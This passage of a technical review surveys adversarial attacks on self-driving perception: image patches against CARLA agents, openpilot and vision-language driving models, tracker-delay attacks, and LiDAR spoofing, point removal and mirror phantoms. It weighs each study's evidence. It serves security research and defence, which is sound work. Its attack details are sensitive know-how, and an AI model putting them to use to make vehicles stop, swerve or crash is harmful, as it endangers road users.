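*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger baseline. In the November 2026 version, simulated cars crossed a junction without traffic lights in 8,695 normal runs and 9,661 runs with false perception. Missed objects, a blind region, phantoms, delayed information and a drift in angle all significantly raised the odds of a collision. A drift in a straight line brought the car closer to other vehicles but didn't significantly increase collisions. The study covers only one kind of junction, and the errors that matter most could be different on a highway.

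*Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) runs each scenario once with the error and once without, so comparing the two runs shows which failures the error caused. The simulator is a simple highway program without sensors, so the errors go directly into the car's data about its own state and the nearby traffic.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tests false lane changes like RoboTack's on cars that share sensor data with one another. The attacker alters the shared data so that a vehicle appears to be in a different lane. In closed-loop CARLA runs, making a vehicle appear to move into the victim's lane caused the victim to brake on 9 of 12 roads where it had cruised normally without the attack. In 4 of 10 runs where a stopped vehicle appeared to be out of the way, the victim braked late and the time to collision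 fell from 2.6 seconds to below 1.5 seconds, making these runs near misses by this report's definitions.

Researchers have also injected errors at other points in the stack. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recorded a driving agent's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Every safety system under test then faces exactly the same failure, so any difference in outcome comes from the safety system. *FaultGene* (2026) injects faults much earlier in the stack, in tests that connect driving hardware to a simulator. Its faults delay sensor data, misalign sensors or flip bits in the processors, and the software itself determines the size of the resulting perception error. Tests that draw an adversarial patch in the simulated scene have the same advantage, since the software determines the error there too.

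## Showing adversarial patches to complete driving agents in simulation

Researchers who draw a patch into the simulated scene do not have to choose the size or timing of a perception error, but the result depends on how the simulator renders the patch and how much the attacker knows about the agent.

### Three agents from the CARLA Leaderboard

Wong and colleagues attacked TCP, NEAT and Rails, three camera-only agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, without changing the agents' published code, network weights or settings. They tested the agents on a straight road and a right turn in Town 2, one of CARLA's ready-made towns. When not attacked, all three agents drove through both without an infraction.

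The attacker in this study knows the weights of the agent's neural network but not the rest of its software, and cannot alter the satellite positioning. To make a patch, the team drove the agent through the location five to eight times and saved the camera images. They pasted a candidate patch into each image at the right size and angle, then adjusted its pixels to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from what the attacker wants. For a network that outputs waypoints, the loss for stopping the car is

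L = Σ (x<sub>i</sub>² + y<sub>i</sub>²)

where (x<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>i</sub>) is the position of waypoint i relative to the car. The loss is smallest when every waypoint lies at the car's own position, and the controller follows such a path by standing still. For a network that outputs commands directly, the loss is 1 minus the brake command. The steering loss instead measures the distance from a chosen speed and steering angle.

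All three agents stopped on the straight road and failed to complete the route. For TCP, the team also tried a patch of random noise and a patch optimised without correcting for the simulator's lighting. The car drove past both, so the optimised pattern mattered. The team ran each TCP test three times and got the same result each time, but three stops in three independent runs are compatible with a true attack success rate as low as 37 per cent.

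The conditions favoured the attacker. CARLA's simulated daylight bleached the patches' colours, so the team switched off lighting effects on them, which made them look more like an illuminated screen than a print on asphalt. The patches were also large. The paper lists them as "4m²" for stopping and "6m²" for steering, with two patches for each steering attack. It lists their resolution similarly, for example as "18px²", so the numbers probably give the side length of a square. A stopping patch would then be 4 metres wide, enough to cover a whole lane.

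### Steering attacks that changed the plan but not the car

The steering patches were meant to send the car left into the opposing lane on the straight road and to make it continue straight at the turn. Every patch failed at first, although the network's predicted path bent as intended. On the straight road, TCP's aim angle, the direction in which its waypoints point, swung left, but the steering commands did not.

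To find which part of the software stopped the attack, the team then replaced the network's aim angle with a constant left turn, which is more than any patch could achieve. The car still stayed in its lane because TCP's satellite-positioning rule overrides waypoints that point too far from the next route target. When the team switched this rule off, the patches made TCP leave its lane.

NEAT still turned right despite the patch, even with its rule switched off. Wong and colleagues suspect its PID controller is the reason, but their own injection test suggests that the controller is not the whole explanation. When they switched off the rule and injected a constant left turn, the controller passed it on and NEAT left its lane. The patch had only weakened the predicted right turn, so it may have changed the path too little or too briefly.

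They also checked the routes in the Leaderboard's driving scenarios and found that the rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30 per cent of locations in Town 2. Whether attacks would work in the other 70 per cent is unknown, because nobody has tested more than two places there. An attacker who knows about the rule might also get around it. For example, if the rule tolerates a difference of 20 degrees and the next target lies straight ahead, a patch that bends the path by 40 degrees triggers the rule and achieves nothing. A patch that bends the path by 15 degrees does not trigger it, and a car at 5 metres per second would drift 1.3 metres in a second. The attacker in this study did not know the rules and did not optimise for such a path.

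Unfortunately, the paper describes no steering attack on Rails. Such an attack would have shown whether a patch can steer an agent that outputs steering commands directly and does not use route targets from satellite positioning.

### A dirty road patch that steered openpilot

In an earlier study, *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) succeeded in steering a car with a patch. They attacked the lane centring in openpilot 0.6.6, which had no other source to check the camera against. In that version, a network detected the lane lines and a controller steered along the middle between them. The patch looked like a dirty road repair. It used only shades of grey, left the real lane lines visible and was darker than them.

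Steering a car this way takes time, because openpilot limits how fast the steering wheel can turn. The limit was 0.25 degrees per control step of 10 milliseconds, or 1.25 degrees between two camera frames. One fooled frame therefore moves a car at 45 mph sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres, however wrong the detected lane is. If every frame is fooled, the wheel keeps turning at the maximum rate r, and the sideways displacement after t seconds is approximately

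y = v² r t³ / (6 n L)

where v is the car's speed, n the steering ratio (how many degrees the steering wheel turns for each degree at the road wheels) and L the distance between the axles. With n = 15 and L = 2.7 metres, which are typical values, a car at 45 mph has moved 9 centimetres after half a second and 73 centimetres after a full second. That is just about the 73.5 centimetres that Sato and colleagues calculated a car needs to leave its lane on a highway. The attack has to work for some 20 frames in a row, and the controller steers back whenever it lapses.

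Each of those frames also depends on the earlier ones, because the car has already moved. Sato and colleagues therefore simulated the car's motion while optimising the patch, and warped the camera images to match. They tested patches that steered the car left and right on each of 40 recorded clips, and counted an attack as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average driver's reaction time. At least 97.5 per cent succeeded, after 0.9 seconds on average. With a 12-metre patch, the success rate was 66 per cent, compared with zero for a patch optimised for single frames without simulating the motion.

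They then put a patch into the LGSVL simulator, on a highway with a concrete barrier to the left and on a local road with an oncoming truck. On each road, the car started ten times from each of 18 positions, which combined two distances with nine places across the lane. It hit the barrier or the truck in all 360 runs. The result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the simulated car had no emergency braking and no driver, and the patch was 70 metres long and 5.4 metres wide.

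The team tested the safeguards missing from the simulation on a real Toyota Camry running openpilot, at 28 mph on a dead-end road with cardboard boxes beside the lane. The Camry hit the boxes in all ten attacked runs and in none of ten normal ones. Its emergency braking never triggered. The collision warning came in five runs, 0.46 seconds before impact on average, and the lane departure warning never came because it used the same corrupted lane lines. In the attacked runs, the team injected lane-detection errors recorded in the simulator, with no patch on the road. The only printed patch was tested on a paper road at a scale of 1:12 with a stationary camera. The resulting steering angle was 24.5 degrees, close to the 23.4 degrees the patch was designed to cause.

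A controller that accounts for the network's uncertainty can reduce a patch's effect without a second sensor. In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021), openpilot drove past adversarial patches in LGSVL at 20 metres per second and moved 0.8 to 1.2 metres sideways. With a controller that accounted for uncertainty, the car moved only 0.1 to 0.4 metres and stayed in its lane.

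The dirty road patch is now mainly of historical interest because the current openpilot does not steer by lane lines. It is still unknown whether a patch could steer openpilot's end-to-end model, and that cannot be determined from these experiments.

### Why stopping attacks carry over more easily

Wong and colleagues made all three agents stop with the same method, but they needed a separate patch for each one, so only the strategy carried over. Steering is harder for several likely reasons.

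The software has little information that could show a stop is needless. The rules in TCP and NEAT can use the route target to detect a wrong direction, but they can't detect a needless stop because the target doesn't show whether something is blocking the road. A car must be able to stop at any moment for something that only its camera has registered, so a rule that overrode such stops would make it run into real obstacles.

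The car's reaction also helps attacks that make it slow down, because the patch stays in view, and hinders attacks that make it veer sideways, because the car soon leaves the patch behind.

Finally, setting all waypoints to the car's own position, or applying the brake fully, stops any agent on any road, whereas a steering attack needs an angle that suits the road, the speed and the controller. The patch sizes fit this explanation, since one smaller patch stopped each agent, while two larger ones could not steer TCP or NEAT.

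*Off the Rails* (2026) gives some indirect support. It tested patches on planners that generate several possible paths and choose the best-scoring one. On recorded drives, a patch raised the rate of predicted collisions without making the paths fail in other ways. In one recording, the rate rose from 16.7 to 33.3 per cent for two of the planners. A patch with a random texture left collision rates unchanged but had an attack success rate of 100 per cent against one planner. All these percentages are multiples of one twelfth, so they may come from only twelve scenes. The tests also used recorded drives in which no car reacted to the plans.

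Speed errors can cause collisions as well as harmless stops. *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier attack on the agent Transfuser used a pattern on a pedestrian's clothes to make the car speed up and hit them. The pedestrian had to stand still in the middle of the road, facing the car.

### Stop signs on T-shirts

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues tried to make a car stop by putting a pattern on the clothes of pedestrians on the pavement. The pattern was designed to make detectors report a stop sign. They hid it in a picture of a red camellia, which they chose because it already looks a little like a stop sign. The attacker did not know the agent's network, so they optimised the pattern against YOLOv5 instead. YOLOv5 reported a stop sign in 32.6 per cent of test images with the pattern and 0.7 per cent with the plain flower.

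Of the 27 Leaderboard agents that the team tried as test subjects, only SimLingo reliably stopped for real stop signs and drove on when there were none. SimLingo interprets camera images with a language model and converts the text output into driving commands. The team suspects that the other 26 learned to ignore stop signs because the Leaderboard penalises running one only lightly. Those agents would probably react little even to a perfect imitation of a stop sign.

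The car drove up to a junction in CARLA's Town 7 where the team had removed the stop sign. On a signpost, the patched flower stopped the car much as a real stop sign would. It also worked on a pedestrian enlarged to an unrealistic size, but not on one of normal size. The team therefore split the picture between two pedestrians, one slightly behind the other, so that the halves lined up in the camera's view. The pedestrians stood still in some runs and walked at the car's speed in others. A run counted as a success if the car stopped completely while the agent was reporting a stop sign. The table shows the number of successes in ten runs with two pedestrians.

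| Shirts | Standing | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 1 |
| Whole flower, no pattern | 0 | 3 |
| Left half of flower, no pattern | 0 | 3 |
| Right half of flower, no pattern | 0 | 2 |
| Whole flower with pattern | 0 | 5 |
| Left half with pattern | 0 | 3 |
| Right half with pattern | 0 | 2 |

A single pedestrian never stopped the car, whether standing or walking. Two pedestrians stopped it in 19 of 70 runs when they were walking and in none of 70 when they were standing. The walking pedestrians stayed in view longer, and the car had slowed down before it reached the junction.

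The evidence for the adversarial pattern is much weaker. The patched flower stopped the car five times and the plain flower three times. If the pattern added nothing, the patched flower would still get at least five of those eight stops about one time in three. The plain flower also misled the language model more. While the pedestrians were walking, the agent reported stop signs 26 times as often as pedestrians when the flower was plain, and 14 times as often when it had the pattern. The paper's significance tests compare these detections, not the stops. It seems that a red flower on moving shirts can sometimes stop this agent, and the optimised pattern may or may not help.

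The number of detections did not predict the stops either. With the patched flower, the agent reported a stop sign 25.8 times per run on average when the pedestrians stood still and 22.3 times when they walked, but the car stopped only when they walked. The agent also reported a few stop signs at the junction when nobody was there.

### Vision-language agents on a bus shelter and a billboard

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, compared three other driving systems built on vision-language models, which take images and answer in text: Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. They placed patches where advertisements normally go and tested two scenarios in CARLA. In one, a car at 30 km/h approached a pedestrian on a crossing next to a bus shelter with a one-square-metre patch. In the other, a car at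 85 km/h passed a billboard with a barrier to its right. The attacker could only query the models, and each patch took about 6,000 queries.

The models recommended the attacker's chosen action (accelerating towards the pedestrian or turning right towards the barrier) in 73.5 to 76.0 per cent of frames, compared with 3.8 to 6.3 per cent without a patch. The wrong answers lasted six to eight consecutive frames, sampled half a second apart, so a filter that ignores brief errors would not have removed them.

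Fernandez and colleagues call these experiments closed-loop, but they report results only for the models' text: the recommended action, the objects mentioned and the wording of the description. They do not report collisions, lane departures or completed routes. Their success rate is therefore a component-level metric, even though a simulator supplied the images. This matters most for the highway scenario, where the models recommended the turn in 75.6 to 81.7 per cent of frames. These recommendations don't establish that a car would have turned, since TCP's network also turned its aim angle in the direction the attacker wanted, but the car went straight on.

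### Disturbing the camera image

Some tests run the agent as published but don't place the attack in the simulated scene. Sahu and colleagues instead altered the images passing from the virtual camera to the agent. They imitated three attacks: sound waves that shake a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture, electromagnetic interference that adds coloured strips, and small digital changes that make detectors report objects that aren't there. They tested Transfuser and Interfuser, which also use LiDAR, on the same route in dense traffic and left the LiDAR data unaltered.

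The attacker had no knowledge of the agents. The images came at 20 per second, and the attacker altered every image, every fourth image or every eleventh image. The table gives the driving scores for three of the settings. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74.

| Attack | Agent | Every image | Every 4th | Every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | Transfuser | 0.1 | 18 | 36 |
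| Blur | Interfuser | 1.5 | 26 | 70 |
| Ghost objects, weaker version | Transfuser | 23 | 1.1 | 60 |
| Ghost objects, weaker version | Interfuser | 70 | 70 | 42 |
| Interference, strongest version | Transfuser | 0.3 | 100 | 22 |
| Interference, strongest version | Interfuser | 60 | 13 | 100 |

Neither agent finished the route under constant blur. Transfuser had eleven collisions and ran three red lights before it got stuck about two thirds of the way along. Interfuser covered 9 per cent of the route, nearly half of that outside its lane. Chance is an unlikely explanation here, because the effect was large and shrank steadily as the attacks became less frequent.

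The other attacks show no such order. Strong interference stopped Transfuser almost at once when it affected every image, did nothing when it affected every fourth, and caused three collisions when it affected every eleventh. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on whether the distortion covers something important at a critical moment, but with one run per setting the differences could also be due to chance.

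Interfuser seems more robust than Transfuser. Averaged over all 18 attack settings, Interfuser's score fell from 74 to 57, while Transfuser's fell from 100 to 35. Sahu and colleagues credit Interfuser's safety controller, which uses the network's map of surrounding objects to restrict the driving commands. They did not test this explanation by switching the controller off, and the two agents also differ in other ways.

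*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) attacks SimLingo with barely visible image changes. It averages route completion and infractions over ten routes, which should give steadier results than a test over fewer routes.

### Delaying perception

An attack can also leave the driving software with correct but outdated information. Ma, Wang and colleagues did this in *SlowTrack* (2024) by overloading the tracker. Earlier attacks flooded the detector with false boxes, but detectors usually cap the number of boxes they pass on. *SlowTrack* relies on the rule that a tracker keeps an object until the detector has missed it R times in a row. The attack places false boxes in one region of the image just long enough to start new tracks, moves to the next region, and returns to each region before its tracks expire. If the cap is 100 boxes per frame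 and R is 40, the tracker can accumulate up to 4,000 tracks, and it has to compare each of them with every new box. A larger R helps the tracker keep objects that the detector misses, but it also makes this attack stronger.

In tests on recorded video, YOLOv5 and the Kalman-filter tracker SORT took 1,082 milliseconds to process a frame under attack, roughly 50 times as long as normal. A car at 35 mph travels 17 metres in that time.

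To test whether such delays cause crashes, the team modelled them and injected them into Apollo in the LGSVL simulator. In one scenario another vehicle changed lanes, and in the other the car met another vehicle at a junction with a stop sign. They ran each combination ten times. The table combines the two scenarios and compares *SlowTrack* with Overload, one of the two earlier attacks they tested on the detector alone.

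| Tracker | Overload: delay | Overload: crashes | *SlowTrack*: delay | *SlowTrack*: crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 411 ms | 35% | 1,082 ms | 95% |
| FairMOT | 914 ms | 40% | 1,731 ms | 100% |
| ByteTrack | 427 ms | 40% | 621 ms | 85% |
| BoT-SORT | 3,195 ms | 50% | 4,101 ms | 100% |

There were no crashes without an attack. *SlowTrack* caused a crash in 95 per cent of runs on average, and the two earlier attacks did so in about 30 per cent.

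However, longer delays did not always cause more crashes. A delay of 621 milliseconds caused crashes in 85 per cent of runs, while one of over three seconds caused them in 50 per cent. With 20 runs in each case, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The injected delays may have differed from the measured ones. Ma and colleagues write that they based the model on SORT's measurements, yet they report separate crash rates for all four trackers. The experiment shows that Apollo can crash when its camera perception falls far enough behind, but not how much delay that takes.

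The delays also came from digital changes to recorded images. A preliminary version with a patch slowed the SORT pipeline even more, but that test also used recorded video, and the team left open whether the attack would work on a road.

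## LiDAR spoofing in complete driving stacks

A printed patch does little to a LiDAR, which measures distance rather than colour, but laser pulses and mirrors can cause false readings. Researchers have measured how many false points they can create, added those points to recordings or simulators, and observed how driving software responded. No early study did all of this in one continuous test, so each relied on assumptions for the parts it did not measure.

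### How false pulses add and remove points

If the echo of a LiDAR's laser pulse arrives after a time Δt, the surface it came from is at distance

d = cΔt/2

where c is the speed of light. An echo after 200 nanoseconds means a surface 30 metres away, and each nanosecond is worth 15 centimetres. The sensor repeats the measurement in a great many directions, often for ten full scans a second, and the resulting points form a point cloud.

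In a spoofing attack, a device beside the road or in another vehicle detects the LiDAR's pulses and sends pulses of its own. The sensor records each one as an echo from the direction it was scanning and calculates a distance from the arrival time. A reply to the current pulse arrives later than a real echo from the device would, so the false point appears farther away than the device. To place a point closer, the attacker has to predict the LiDAR's next pulse, which is possible if the sensor fires in a fixed rhythm.

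A false pulse can also remove a real point. Many LiDARs record only the strongest return in each direction by default, so a strong false pulse replaces the weaker echo from a pedestrian. The attacker must then get rid of the false point too, because it might look like an obstacle. Sensors and driving software automatically delete points too close to the sensor, where stray reflections are common. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) lists a minimum distance of 40 centimetres in Autoware and 90 centimetres in Apollo for the Velodyne VLP-16, a LiDAR used in several of these studies. Both programs would therefore delete a false point 30 centimetres from the sensor, leaving no point in the pedestrian's direction.

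### Phantom cars made of sixty points

*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) was the first study to carry such an attack through to driving decisions. In a laboratory, the researchers could place about 100 false points in the point cloud of a VLP-16 LiDAR, 60 of them reliably, in a strip 8 degrees wide. They added these points digitally to recordings that Baidu had made on streets in Sunnyvale, California, and ran Apollo's perception software on the result. At first, Apollo detected no phantom obstacle for any of the recorded patterns, for 100 different directions around the car, or for 100 random shapes.

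The team then used Apollo's network to find better positions for the false points. Their program rotated, shifted and stretched the group of points, within the limits of what the laser could do, to make the network more confident that an obstacle was there. With 60 points, it produced a phantom 2 to 8 metres ahead of the car in about 75 per cent of cases. The same points still worked more than 75 per cent of the time, on average, over the next 15 scans, or about 1.5 seconds. Apollo's design contributed to this because it flattened the point cloud into a grid seen from above, which discarded height information, and then counted reflections from the road surface as part of the phantom. One phantom made from 20 false points ended up with 283 points.

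The driving tests used sequences of frames in which the spoofing had succeeded, fed to Apollo 3.0 in Baidu's Sim-control simulator. In one test, a phantom obstacle appeared in front of a car travelling at 43 km/h, and the car stopped within a second. In the other, a car waiting at a red light did not move after the light turned green. Apollo can drive around a stationary obstacle, but by default it needs 15 metres of room.

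These two demonstrations don't establish a success rate. Sim-control also replays recorded sensor data and has no physics engine, so the simulated car moves exactly as Apollo plans. Stopping from 43 km/h in one second requires a deceleration of 12 metres per second squared, twice the maximum that Wang and colleagues assume for a real car. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared would need two seconds and 12 metres to stop, so it would drive through the position of a phantom 5 metres ahead. The test shows that Apollo would brake as hard as it could, but not what would happen to the car or to the phantom's track after that.

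The red-light result is more convincing because a stationary car receives much the same data in a recording as it would in a closed loop, and the attacker doesn't have to aim at a moving target.

### A phantom that the laser passes through

A real car 5 to 8 metres ahead returns about 2,000 points, yet 60 were enough to fake one. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) traced this to how detectors handle hidden and distant cars. Such cars return few points, and the detectors had learned to recognise them without checking whether anything was hiding the car. The team moved the recorded points of 100 partly hidden cars and 100 distant ones to a spot directly in front of the vehicle. Three detectors of different designs (Apollo 5.0's, PointPillars and PointRCNN) still reported every one as a car.

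An attacker therefore doesn't need to know the network, because it is enough to copy the points of a partly hidden car or render them from a 3D model. In tests on around 15,000 KITTI scans, this fooled all three detectors more than 80 per cent of the time once the attacker had over 60 points. Most of these attacks were digital, but two patterns, of 140 and 47 points, were created with a real laser, and the recorded points were added to the same scans. These succeeded 75 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the detector.

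The weakness also suggests a defence. If a phantom car has 60 points where a real one would have 2,000, most of the laser beams that should have stopped at its bodywork carry on and hit whatever is behind it. The team's check, CARLO, looks for this in two steps:

- It counts how many of the points in the direction of a detected car lie behind the car. This takes about 5 milliseconds and settles the clear cases.
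- For the rest, it divides the detected box into small cells and works out how many of them the laser passed through. This takes about 100 milliseconds per car, too long to do for every box.

CARLO took 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle on average and cut the attack success rate to 5.5 per cent. About 0.5 per cent of its alarms were triggered by real vehicles, all of them at least 40 metres away. An attacker who knew about CARLO and tried to shrink the phantom vehicle's bounding box did no better.

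Sun and colleagues didn't run a driving stack, so 5.5 per cent is a component-level result. They also say the defence would fail against an attacker who could inject about 1,500 well-placed points, which could imitate a real car. They suggest that the vehicle should then make an emergency stop to be safe. That is sensible, but an attacker who creates a phantom car wants the vehicle to stop. According to *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, a later attack called PLA-LiDAR can inject thousands of points with the right shape and in the right place.

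### Removing a real pedestrian

CARLO checks only the objects that a detector reports, so it cannot catch an attack that hides an object from the detector. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues exploited this with the removal method described above. Removing an object is easier than creating a phantom because the false points don't have to form a particular shape, as long as they land close enough to the sensor.

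In hardware tests, the attack removed every point across 45 degrees of a VLP-16 LiDAR's view from 2.5 metres away. It was weaker in daylight and at longer distances, which were tested up to 10 metres. In another test, a pedestrian walked past 4 metres in front of a parked vehicle, with the attacking device 8 metres from the LiDAR. While the pedestrian was in the attacked region, all of their points disappeared and Autoware's perception no longer detected them.

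A moving car is harder to attack because the spoofing device has to follow its LiDAR. The team drove a car at about 5 km/h towards a traffic cone 5 metres ahead and used a camera to track the car's LiDAR. The attack removed at least 90 per cent of the cone's points 92.7 per cent of the time, and all of them 83.6 per cent of the time.

They also modelled the attack on 200 pedestrians and cars in KITTI recordings, deleting points over a widening angle until the perception software stopped detecting the object.

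| Perception software | Pedestrian lost at | Car lost at |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 2° | 6° |
| Apollo 5.0 | 3° | 15° |
| Autoware | 8° | 23° |

Autoware's angles are larger partly because the team counted an attack on it as successful only when no points of the object were left. With the other two, the detector's confidence fell below its threshold while part of the object was still visible. All these angles are well within the 45 degrees measured indoors.

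The team tested the attack with Apollo 5.0 in the LGSVL simulator. A car accelerated to 32 km/h on a single-lane road with a pedestrian or a stationary car on a crossing ahead. They tried five positions for the obstacle, removed all LiDAR points across either 5 or 10 degrees, and began the attack when the car was 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 metres away. Without an attack, Apollo stopped more than 10 metres short, so the attacks planned for 10 metres never started. In the other attacks, the car could speed up again and hit the obstacle. Hiding the obstacle for 40 per cent of the drive was enough to cause a collision. The team reports speed curves but no collision rate, so the results don't show how often the attack failed.

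A short disappearance is enough to cause a crash because the car needs distance to brake. At 32 km/h, a car braking at 6 metres per second squared takes 6.6 metres to stop, so a crash is unavoidable if the pedestrian reappears 5 metres ahead. At 7 metres, a 5-degree gap is only 60 centimetres wide, about the width of a person, so the pedestrian may well come back into view at about that distance. A 10-degree gap is twice as wide and hides them for longer.

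The simulation is weakest on range. The simulated device stood beside the crossing, and each attack that ran began with the car at least 20 metres away. The team had tested the attack on hardware only up to 10 metres, so every simulated crash assumed a range they had not demonstrated. The simulation also assumed that every point in the region disappeared. A driving speed of 32 km/h is also far above the 5 km/h at which the team had kept the laser on a moving sensor.

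They also tested two defences against removal. The better one, which uses the horizontal angles of the returns, detected every attack trace and raised a false alarm in 0.02 per cent of normal cases. If that rate applies to each scan, a LiDAR with ten scans a second would produce a false alarm about every eight minutes, too often for the car to make an emergency stop each time.

### Newer sensors and longer distances

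The VLP-16 fires its pulses at predictable intervals. Newer LiDARs have two features that make spoofing harder. Timing randomization varies the interval between pulses, so an attacker can't predict the next one. An error of 100 nanoseconds puts a false point 15 metres from its intended position, which ruins the shape of a phantom car. Pulse fingerprinting gives the sensor's pulses a recognisable pattern, and the sensor rejects echoes that lack it.

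Takami Sato, Yuki Hayakawa and colleagues examined new-generation LiDARs in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023). According to tests summarised in *Navigating Threats*, the new features of such sensors cast doubt on attacks that inject a chosen pattern, which phantom cars depend on, but still allow a new kind of removal attack that doesn't need to be synchronised with the sensor.

*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes how this kind of removal works. The attacker sends pulses at a much higher rate than the LiDAR does, so nearly every measurement receives several false returns. The attacked part of the point cloud becomes noise that contains almost nothing of the real scene. The paper also cites earlier research in which no existing countermeasure reliably prevented serious failures such as missed pedestrians.

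Unlike a clean gap in the point cloud, a sector full of random points could lead a driving system to assume a broken sensor and stop. That would protect the pedestrian, and the attack would cause only a needless stop. Whether a given stack does this depends on its planner and fault handling, and can't be determined from the spoofing rate alone.

The newer sensors thus reduced the threat from phantom objects more than the threat from the removal of real ones. Distance and speed also limit attacks. At 60 km/h, a car needs 23 metres to stop under full braking and 41 metres to stop gently. To prevent even a late emergency stop, an attacker standing beside a pedestrian has to reach the LiDAR from well over 23 metres and keep the laser on it as the car approaches. The early experiments, at 5 km/h and up to 10 metres, did not test this. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Sato and other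 colleagues, 2025) examines attacks on an automated vehicle at high speed and long distance. The area that attacks can cover has also grown. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attackers replaced nearly all points across 80 degrees of the sensor's view.

### False walls that move the car's own position

Nagata and colleagues instead used spoofing to disrupt a vehicle's estimate of its own motion. Many robots and some vehicles make this estimate by matching each LiDAR scan with earlier ones. If an attacker injects a false wall and moves it back and forth, the matching software can attribute the wall's movement to the vehicle. Earlier attacks of this kind worked mainly in open places with few real structures to match. Nagata and colleagues designed their wall to work in streets and buildings too. In an outdoor test with a real laser, it disrupted the position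 estimate where two older methods had no effect.

They cite an analysis according to which a position error of 0.29 metres on an ordinary road, or 0.74 metres on a highway, could take a car out of its lane. But their experiments only altered recordings and measured the position error, so no car steered by the corrupted estimate. Self-driving cars may also be harder to mislead than robots because, as Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out, they typically locate themselves on a detailed map and combine several sensors to reach lane-level precision. The defence that Nagata and colleagues propose also uses more than one sensor, comparing the LiDAR's estimate with one from inertial sensors, which laser light can't affect. It detected the errors with over 90 per cent accuracy.

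### Mirrors

Timing randomization and pulse fingerprinting help a LiDAR reject light from other sources, but they should not help against a mirror, which returns the sensor's own pulses. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) used mirrors to add and remove objects in LiDAR data without any electronics.

A LiDAR calculates each point's position as if the beam had travelled in a straight line. If a beam hits a mirror 5 metres away, reflects to a wall 4 metres from the mirror and returns by the same route, the LiDAR records a point 9 metres away, behind the mirror, where there may be only road. A mirror can also deflect beams that would have hit a real object, so the LiDAR records no points from that object.

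The team tested both effects with a Kia Soul that carried a 128-line LiDAR and ran Autoware.AI. For removal, they stood a mirror in front of a traffic cone 4 metres from the parked car. The cone's points vanished at every angle they tried, from 0 to 45 degrees, and Autoware's map showed free road where the cone and the mirror stood. They didn't drive the car at the cone in autonomous mode, so this test shows only the effect on perception.

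An array of mirror tiles at the corner of a junction created a phantom object. With two tiles, Autoware reported an unknown object. With four, it reported a car with 65 per cent confidence, and with six, its confidence rose to 74 per cent.

They then let Autoware drive towards the six-tile array at 8 km/h, with a safety driver on board. The car stopped in every successful attack, and the angle of the mirrors determined when it stopped. At 30 degrees, the phantom appeared only when the car was a few metres away and nearly halfway round the turn, and the car braked abruptly. At 45 degrees it stopped early in the turn, and at 60 degrees before the turn. This is the section's strongest evidence for needless stops, because the test used a real sensor, a complete stack and a real car. But Yahia and colleagues don't say how many attempts failed, and a car at 8 km/h can stop within a metre. At higher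 speeds the phantom would be in view for a shorter time.

### Whether the following car has to crash

The crash in this study happened only in CARLA. The team used their outdoor recordings to fit formulas that predict how many false points a mirror produces, where they appear and how likely they are to appear at each distance. They then used the formulas to add false points to the LiDAR data of a simulated car approaching a T-junction with a second car behind it. The first car braked from just over 25 km/h to a standstill in about a second, and the second car ran into it. The crash occurred with all three mirror arrangements tested.

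It is unclear how the false points could have triggered the brakes. The first car used BehaviorAgent, a rule-based driver supplied with CARLA that normally takes other vehicles' positions from the simulator instead of from a sensor, and the paper doesn't describe the detector that connected the false points to it. The number of false points is also questionable in one of the three cases. The smallest mirror, at 30 degrees, produced about 200 in the simulation, but a mirror of the same size and angle returned at most 25 in the outdoor trials.

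The second car matters even more. Yahia and colleagues write that it followed basic rules for keeping a safe distance and reacted with a delay, but give neither the distance nor the delay. Suppose both cars travel at speed v, the first brakes at a₁, and the second brakes at a₂ after a reaction time t. The second car avoids a collision if the gap between them is at least

gap = vt + v²/2a₂ − v²/2a₁

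The first term is the distance the second car covers before it brakes, and the other two together are the difference between the braking distances. Stopping from 25 km/h in one second makes a₁ 6.9 metres per second squared. The table shows the smallest safe gap for the two braking rates used earlier.

| Reaction time of the second car | Gap needed, full braking (6.0 m/s²) | Gap needed, gentler braking (3.4 m/s²) |
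|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4.0 m | 7.1 m |
| 1.0 s | 7.5 m | 10.6 m |
| 1.5 s | 11.0 m | 14.0 m |
| 2.5 s | 17.9 m | 21.0 m |

At this speed, a car that keeps two seconds behind the one in front has a gap of 13.9 metres. With full braking, it avoids a crash if it reacts within 1.9 seconds. At a gap of 5 metres, it has to react within about 0.6 seconds. An automated follower with a normal gap should therefore stop in time, while an inattentive driver or one who follows closely would not. Whether a simulation ends in a crash depends largely on the gap and reaction delay chosen for the following car.

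The crashes in all three runs are little evidence about the mirror arrangements, because each arrangement caused the same emergency stop in front of the same following car. A run with a real pedestrian in place of the phantom would have been a useful control. If the following car had crashed then too, its following distance would have been unsafe for ordinary traffic. The attack would still be to blame for the unexpected stop, but estimating the chance that such a stop leads to a collision would require data on how closely people actually follow other cars.

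## Attacks on combined camera and LiDAR perception

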